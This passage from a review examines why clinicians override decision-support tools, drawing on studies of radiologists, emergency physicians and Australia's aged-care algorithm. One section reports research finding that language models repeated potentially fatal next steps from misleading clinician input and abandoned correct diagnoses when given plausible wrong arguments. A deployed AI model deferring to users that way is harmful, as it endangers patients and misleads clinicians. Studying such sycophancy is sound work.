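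The physicians had information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers had electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for only some patients, so they left the recordings out of the main model. When they added them for those patients, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all the untested patients at highest risk. An algorithm that ignored the recordings would therefore have overstated the danger, and physicians were partly right to disagree with it. But this doesn't justify their decisions about the many high-risk patients who never had an electrocardiogram, which is cheap, harmless and routine whenever anyone suspects a heart problem.

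Physicians may also have recognised the risk but thought these patients unsuitable for invasive treatment. The researchers excluded patients with known reasons to avoid it, then used a natural experiment. Some shifts test more patients than others, and patients do not choose which shift is on duty when they fall ill. Patients who arrived at similar times but on different shifts had similar recorded characteristics. Their preferences and unrecorded symptoms were probably similar too, so neither should distort the comparison.

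Arriving on a shift that tested more made no clear difference for the average patient. But for high-risk patients, arriving on one of the shifts that tested most reduced deaths over the following year by 2.5 percentage points, or 32%, which implies a fall from about eight deaths per 100 patients to a little over five. Physicians on the other shifts were evidently not testing some patients who needed the test.

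The extent of under-testing is much less certain than its existence. Depending on the policy they simulated, the researchers estimated that the number of patients who should have had a test but did not was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number who did. They suggest that physicians rely on too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. If so, telling physicians to order fewer tests would not help, because more high-risk patients were also missed on the shifts with the least testing.

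### Breast cancer patients treated outside the guidelines

A German study appears to show that patients can gain when clinicians depart from guidelines. Jacke, Albert and Kalder (2015), in *The adherence paradox*, compared women treated for breast cancer at three hospitals in 1996–97 with women treated there in 2003–04. Between the two periods, Germany introduced a stricter national guideline, and panels of specialists began to discuss each patient's treatment. Survival improved significantly only among women whose treatment departed from the guideline in force at the time.

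The researchers infer that the panels had learned when to set the guideline aside. Their five-year survival figures, adjusted for several differences between patients, support this less than the headline suggests.

| Patients | 1996–97 | 2003–04 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, guideline followed | 89.6% | 89.9% | +0.3 |
| All, guideline not followed | 76.4% | 84.6% | +8.2 |
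| Local residents, guideline followed | 87.1% | 92.2% | +5.1 |
| Local residents, guideline not followed | 79.6% | 82.5% | +2.9 |

Survival improved more among women treated outside the guideline, but it remained lower than among women treated according to it. Among local residents, survival improved more for women whose doctors followed the guideline, although neither group's change was statistically significant. Comparing the two groups within each period comes closer to testing whether departures help. Women treated according to the guideline had slightly higher survival in every period, but those differences could also be due to chance.

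Selection could explain the whole gain. The share of women with high-grade tumours fell from 45% in the first period to 15% in the second. These tumours have very abnormal-looking cells and tend to grow quickly. The researchers adjusted for tumour size, hormone receptors and spread to the lymph nodes, but not for grade. The make-up of the groups also changed, since the share of women whose treatment followed the guideline rose from 13% to 35%. Cancer treatment probably improved for everyone in those years, and women whose survival rate was already 90% had less room to benefit.

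Selection could also hide a real benefit. The Tenon tumour board, for example, was most likely to depart from its guideline for women over 80. These women are more likely than younger patients to die within five years whatever the board decides, so a simple comparison would make the departures look harmful even if all of them were good decisions.

The German study also defined departure very broadly. It measured treatment against 104 indicators and counted a woman as treated outside the guideline if her care failed any that applied to her. By that standard, 65% of the women in the second period received care that departed from the guideline. The study did not record whether a panel had chosen the departure, someone had forgotten a step or the patient had asked for something else. Patients' preferences may matter more here than with anticoagulants, since Jacke and colleagues cite research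 in which up to half of patients disagreed with the treatment their physicians recommended.

### Harm after an overridden drug alert

The overall injury rate after clinicians override drug alerts can hide a large difference between appropriate and inappropriate overrides. Suppose reviewers judge 800 of 1,000 overrides appropriate and 200 inappropriate. If 16 patients in the first group and 20 in the second come to harm, the overall rate is 3.6%, but it is 2% after appropriate overrides and 10% after inappropriate ones.

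That difference would suggest that the reviewers can recognise a dangerous override. It would not prove that following the alerts would have prevented all 20 injuries, because patients who need a risky drug are often very ill, and the alternative may also be dangerous. The reviewers also need to judge each override before they learn the outcome, since it is easy to call a decision inappropriate once they know it ended in a bleed.

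An override can also be harmless at first and become dangerous later. In the Boston study of drug interaction warnings, clinicians often failed to order the monitoring they had promised. Prescribing the two drugs together may have been reasonable with that monitoring, so a researcher who blamed any later injury on the override itself would overlook the failure to monitor.

### When nobody can override

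Since November 2025, an algorithm in Australia has decided how much government-funded care an older person receives at home. A trained assessor collects the information but cannot change the result. According to Liao, early official guidance had promised assessors a way to override the algorithm, but the government removed it before the system went live.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited funds consistently and fairly. Yesil's *Australia Senate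 Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that a Senate committee also called for a power to override and linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care.

The Ombudsman did not examine whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The case therefore shows that a ban on overrides prevents assessors from correcting results they consider wrong. It does not show how often those corrections would have been right.

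Australia's ban on overrides could help to answer that question. Outcome studies usually cannot measure how people fare under advice that a professional would have rejected, but under the ban those people receive what the algorithm decides. If assessors recorded the level of care they would have chosen, researchers could check whether people whom assessors would have given more care went into hospital more often than others with the same classification. Swerissen, a professor of public health, would use data from across the system to improve the algorithm and let assessors override it when circumstances warrant.

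## What happens when missing context is supplied

Outcome studies have to estimate how patients would have fared if clinicians had decided differently. Experiments can test the cause of an override more directly. Researchers show clinicians cases that differ only in whether they include a particular fact, such as the patient's medical history. If clinicians depart from the advice more often when they have the fact, it must have influenced them, regardless of which reason they might have selected from a menu.

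Researchers can also give the fact to the tool and see whether its advice changes. Each explanation of overrides predicts a different result.

| Explanation | If clinicians receive the context | If the tool receives it too |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | They depart from the advice where the context makes it wrong, and their decisions improve | The advice improves and most overrides disappear |
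| Deliberate non-compliance | They depart where the context gives them a reason to, and otherwise mostly comply | Some overrides remain, because clinicians weigh the same facts differently |
| Habit, overload, fear or misjudgement | They override about as often as before, or use the context badly | Overrides continue even where the advice is right |

A single override can involve both missing context and deliberate non-compliance, so giving clinicians more context cannot fully separate the two. Giving the tool the same context is more informative, because if the clinician still disagrees with the new advice, the missing context was not the whole reason for the override.

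### Chest X-rays with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with a software program's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The software estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities from the image alone.

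A patient's history can change what an X-ray means. A pale patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

For each abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad groups of abnormalities, those in the lungs and those in the heart and centre of the chest.

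Giving radiologists the clinical history reduced the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4.0%, or a little less than one percentage point of a gap of about 22. Showing them the software's predictions did not significantly improve their estimates on average, although the software alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

So the radiologists did have useful information that the software lacked. The 4.0% may be somewhat too high, because the five specialists had also read the history, so radiologists who saw it were more likely to agree with them even when it misled everyone.

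The experiment gives less support to the idea that missing context explains most disagreements with the software. If that were true, radiologists should have moved further from the software's estimates once they could read the history. On average, the distance did not differ significantly from when they had only the image, which the software also had. The history may still have brought some radiologists closer to the software and taken others further away, since such changes can cancel out in an average.

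A larger set of readings also suggests that the benefit of context is uneven. *CheXthought* (2026) collected readers' written reasoning about some 50,000 chest X-rays, most of which came with clinical context. Readers who used the context did better on 29.4% of the images, worse on 26.7%, and no differently on the rest. Context helped most with conditions that are often stated or implied in the reason for the X-ray, such as an enlarged heart in a patient with known heart failure. The readers chose whether to mention the context, so these figures are weaker evidence than the experiment's.

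### Why accurate predictions did not help

Seeing the software's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the software's. This helped when the software was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when the software was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors in how the radiologists combined the predictions with their own reading.

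One error was automation neglect, which means giving the software's prediction too little weight. The researchers' model works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the software) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who combined the two perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The best-fitting values for the radiologists were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*.

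Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of an abnormality. The software then produces a result that is nine times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones, among X-rays she would read the same way. Her estimate should fall to 10%, but if she gives the result only 0.26 of its proper weight, it falls to 36%.

The other error was to treat the software's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect. Suppose 10% of all patients have the abnormality. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and estimates the probability at 40%, while the software estimates 30%. If 35% of patients with this pair of estimates turn out to have the abnormality, the radiologist should lower her estimate to 35%.

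But if she treats the prediction as separate evidence, she counts the same hazy patch twice. She takes the software's 30% as a further warning because it is higher than the usual 10%, and with the weights that fitted the radiologists, her estimate rises to about 50%.

If she had given both estimates their full weight, her own would have risen to 72%. In a case like this, automation neglect reduces the error from double counting. If a hospital persuaded its radiologists to trust the software more without teaching them that it uses the same information they do, their estimates could get worse.

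Double counting can explain why the predictions sometimes did harm. Automation neglect alone cannot, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. In 22.5% of readings, double counting would have pushed the radiologist the wrong way, and the predictions increased the gap with the specialists by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, it would have pushed the radiologist the right way without overshooting, and the gap shrank by 9.5 points. In the remaining half, where overshooting was possible, the gap grew by 3.2 points.

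These radiologists had studied 50 examples of the software's output and passed a comprehension test, and only 16% of them thought it inaccurate. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists knowingly departed from the predictions, but they misjudged how much the predictions should change their minds.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to the software alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction. For abnormalities in the lungs, this policy involved a radiologist in at most 51% of cases, even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful. The researchers also found that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be worth involving them, with the software's help, in many more cases. They did not test whether training could teach radiologists to do this.

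In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists to find out who gained from the software. He counted each estimate as a yes or no and looked at 15 findings instead of two groups. Accuracy was 90.1% without the software and 90.6% with it.

Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more, which makes sense because they had more errors to correct. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy also gained more. If two radiologists are both right 90% of the time, but one is 91% confident on average and the other 99%, the first has a better idea of when to give way. A typical difference in how well confidence matched accuracy was associated with a difference in gains of about half a percentage point. This association doesn't prove that teaching radiologists to judge their own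 accuracy would help.

### When the software displaces the history

Software can also change how clinicians use the context they have. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with varied access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without the predictions, the history helped most in the cases where it had the most to offer. But when radiologists saw both, their assessments moved further from a fully informed benchmark in the cases where the history should have helped most.

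Some loss is reasonable, because the history has less to add when software makes the image easier to interpret. But once the prediction was available, these radiologists lost about 2.6 times as much of the history's benefit as a perfect reasoner would have. The loss appeared in all but the most skilled groups.

The radiologists seemed to work just as hard, but they paid less attention to the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the software's. This is compatible with automation neglect, because a radiologist can pay less attention to the history when shown a prediction and still give the prediction too little weight. It may also be consistent with Agarwal and colleagues, who found no significant change in the average value of the history when they added the predictions. A loss concentrated in the cases where history matters most may barely change the average.

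If a radiologist overlooks a telling detail in the patient's history and agrees with the software, a hospital that counts overrides would not detect the error, because there is no override to investigate.

### Adding a patient's circumstances to a guideline case

Mercuri, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *When Guidelines Don't Guide*, varied patients' social circumstances rather than the medical information varied in the X-ray experiments. They gave 28 experienced emergency physicians and 28 residents, who are doctors still training in the specialty, written cases that were each covered by a guideline. Some versions described a typical patient, while others added a circumstance that might make the usual care less suitable.

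With typical patients, the experienced physicians followed the guideline in 80% of cases, and the residents did so about as often. When a case included a special circumstance, the rate fell to 56% among the experienced physicians and 67% among the residents. The residents evidently knew the guidelines as well as the experienced physicians did, so ignorance cannot explain why the experienced physicians departed from them more often in these cases.

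Experienced physicians departed from the guideline in 20% of the typical cases and 44% of those with extra context. Because the researchers controlled which cases contained that context, the difference is good evidence that context causes departures. However, nearly half of the departures in the second group might have happened anyway. The proportion in ordinary practice could be very different, since the researchers chose circumstances likely to matter.

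In a blog post with the same title, Mercuri argues that such departures can be a sign of expertise. He gives two examples. In the first, a professional hockey player has injured his ankle, and the guideline advises against an X-ray. An unnecessary X-ray does little harm, but a missed fracture could damage the player's career. In the second, an anxious mother brings in a child with a sore throat. Two of her other children recently took antibiotics for sore throats, but no test has shown that this child has a bacterial infection.

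The hockey player's job affects how serious a missed fracture would be for him, but the mother's anxiety doesn't make an antibiotic more likely to help her child. Mercuri asks whether it would be better to put her at ease, but a careful explanation might do that as well as a prescription. So context can lead a physician to depart from a guideline without justifying the departure, and the experiment measured only whether physicians departed.

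Physicians reading the written cases were also given the relevant circumstance, which they would have to discover in a clinic. Between 2007 and 2009, researchers sent actors posing as patients to 111 internal medicine physicians at 14 American practices. The physicians did not know which patients were actors. Each actor hinted at a possible medical complication and at a possible problem in the patient's life, such as lack of transport, money trouble or the need to care for a relative. If the physician asked about either one, the actor revealed whether it was real.

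Physicians followed up on 63% of the medical hints but only 51% of the hints about the patient's life. Their treatment plans were worse when a case contained information they had to uncover.

| What lay behind the hints | Visits that ended with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affected treatment | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
| A problem in the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

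Physicians usually had to ask about the problem to make a good plan, but asking was often not enough, because some learned of the problem and did not change the treatment. The study used only four scenarios and gave physicians a chance to make a mistake at every visit, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in practice.

Even so, the results weaken a common defence of overrides, that clinicians know about circumstances the tool has no data on, such as a patient being unable to afford her medicine. In about half of these visits, the physician did not ask about such circumstances. A clinician who overrides advice without asking has no more information about them than the tool does.

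### Telling the tool what the clinician thinks

Clinicians can supply context to a language model by typing it in. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when clinicians include their own opinions. They used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight language models, in 21 versions that differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

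Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then received the same description with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one condition, the reasoning came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. In another, it imitated that of a less experienced clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed some harmful next steps.

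The expert's input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every model improved. The misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points on average. The drop ranged from zero in one version of Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points in GPT-4o, which the first version of Penda's tool used.

The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate copying from better reasoning, so the 20.4-point improvement does not measure how much context the models had been missing.

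Models also copied dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated each harmful next step by how badly it could injure a patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while the version of Gemini 3 Pro that reasoned most repeated 11.1%. Discarding suggestions that a model made in half or fewer of its runs lowered the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% and retained 73.1% of the experts' helpful steps.

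Admitting doubt also helped. When clinicians began their message by saying they had low confidence, three models tested this way recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. However, GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous steps.

The researchers then challenged the models' diagnoses with clinicians' arguments. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis in 100% of cases when the argument was right, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis in 97% of cases when the argument was plausible but wrong. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis in only about 6 to 7% of cases, but they accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. Models released since then may behave differently.

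These results make it harder to test whether missing context causes overrides by giving the tool more information. After seeing the expert's reasoning, models had at least three next steps in common with the clinician in 53.8% of runs, up from 20.3%. A clinician who types in an opinion and receives advice that agrees with it has nothing to override, so the override rate would fall whether the tool had gained a missing fact or copied the clinician's mistake.

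A cleaner test would give the tool the new fact without the clinician's conclusion. For example, a doctor could enter "black stools since Tuesday" without adding "so I would stop the anticoagulant". Lopez and colleagues similarly suggest that clinicians who use a compliant model should ask for its answer before giving their own.

### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

If clinicians override tools because they have better information, they should reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Two experiments that tested this had opposite results.

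CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* describes a study of 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals. They read cases of patients receiving antibiotics through a drip and decided whether each patient could switch to tablets, sometimes with advice from software. For most cases, their decisions were similar with and without the advice, and they could identify and ignore incorrect recommendations.

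The exception was advice not to switch, which clinicians were significantly more likely to follow. In interviews, they described a culture of caution when the right course is uncertain. This fits the argument that fear makes clinicians more willing to accept advice to keep treating than advice to do less. Clinicians opened the software's explanations in only 9% of the cases that offered them, so they mostly judged the advice by what they already knew about such patients.

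Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, removed that knowledge by inventing a disease and a drug for two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically.

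| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Gave it to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave it to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of its effectiveness | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

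The physicians followed the labels and continued to believe them after seeing 60 results. In the second experiment they also concluded that a useless drug worked. In the first experiment, where the researchers asked how reliable the physicians thought the AI was, those who thought it more reliable were no more likely to follow it.

The physicians' own choices made the error hard to discover. To learn that the drug did nothing, they had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but on average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Many treated patients recovered, which made the drug seem to work. Real clinicians face the same difficulty when they follow a tool's advice almost every time, because they rarely see how patients fare when the advice isn't followed.

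Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was unproven. That justification is weaker for their final ratings, since by then they could have relied on what they had seen.

The contrast between the two experiments suggests that clinicians catch wrong advice when they have independent knowledge to check it against. The British clinicians knew about antibiotics and had details of each patient, while the physicians in the other study had only a label and a result. But independent knowledge is not always enough, as the Lahore trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* shows. Physicians in that trial ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of realistic cases without planted errors, but in only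 76.1% with them.

Clinicians can also agree with wrong advice without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians made the same mistake as the AI in 56.9% of consultations when they saw its incorrect suggestion and in 40.4% when the suggestion was hidden. The difference could be due to chance. The physicians and the software had much of the same misleading information, so they often made the same errors. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a researcher would have attributed all the shared errors to the advice.

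### From test cases to real patients

Experiments with written cases probably exaggerate how much clinicians use context. A written case presents the important facts with few irrelevant ones, and the clinician has no other patients waiting. The actors' visits are closer to ordinary practice, and physicians often failed to ask for the facts during them. Written cases also leave out things that might give clinicians good reason to override, such as how ill a patient looks.

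Reading an X-ray in an experiment resembles the real task. Many radiologists already work remotely, and those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford. But they moved a slider instead of writing a report, and their decisions affected no patients. They also had little time to learn from the software's successes and failures, whereas the radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed for years came to reject far fewer of their software's flags. The amount of automation neglect in the experiment may therefore be more typical of new users than of experienced ones.

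The value of the radiologists' extra information also depends on what the software uses. The software in the experiment came from a 2019 project and used only images. If a tool also used the referring doctor's notes, radiologists would have less information that it lacked, though they might still make mistakes when combining its predictions with their own assessments.

Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to real decisions, because doctors usually know something about the disease and have more than two options. Their study is better evidence that physicians can fail to learn from contrary results than it is of how often they do so in hospitals.

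Even when clinicians' decisions improve as an experiment led researchers to expect, patients may not noticeably benefit. In a trial of an AI assistant with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, the tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many primary care patients recover within days whatever the clinician decides, so even a real improvement in care could be hard to detect.
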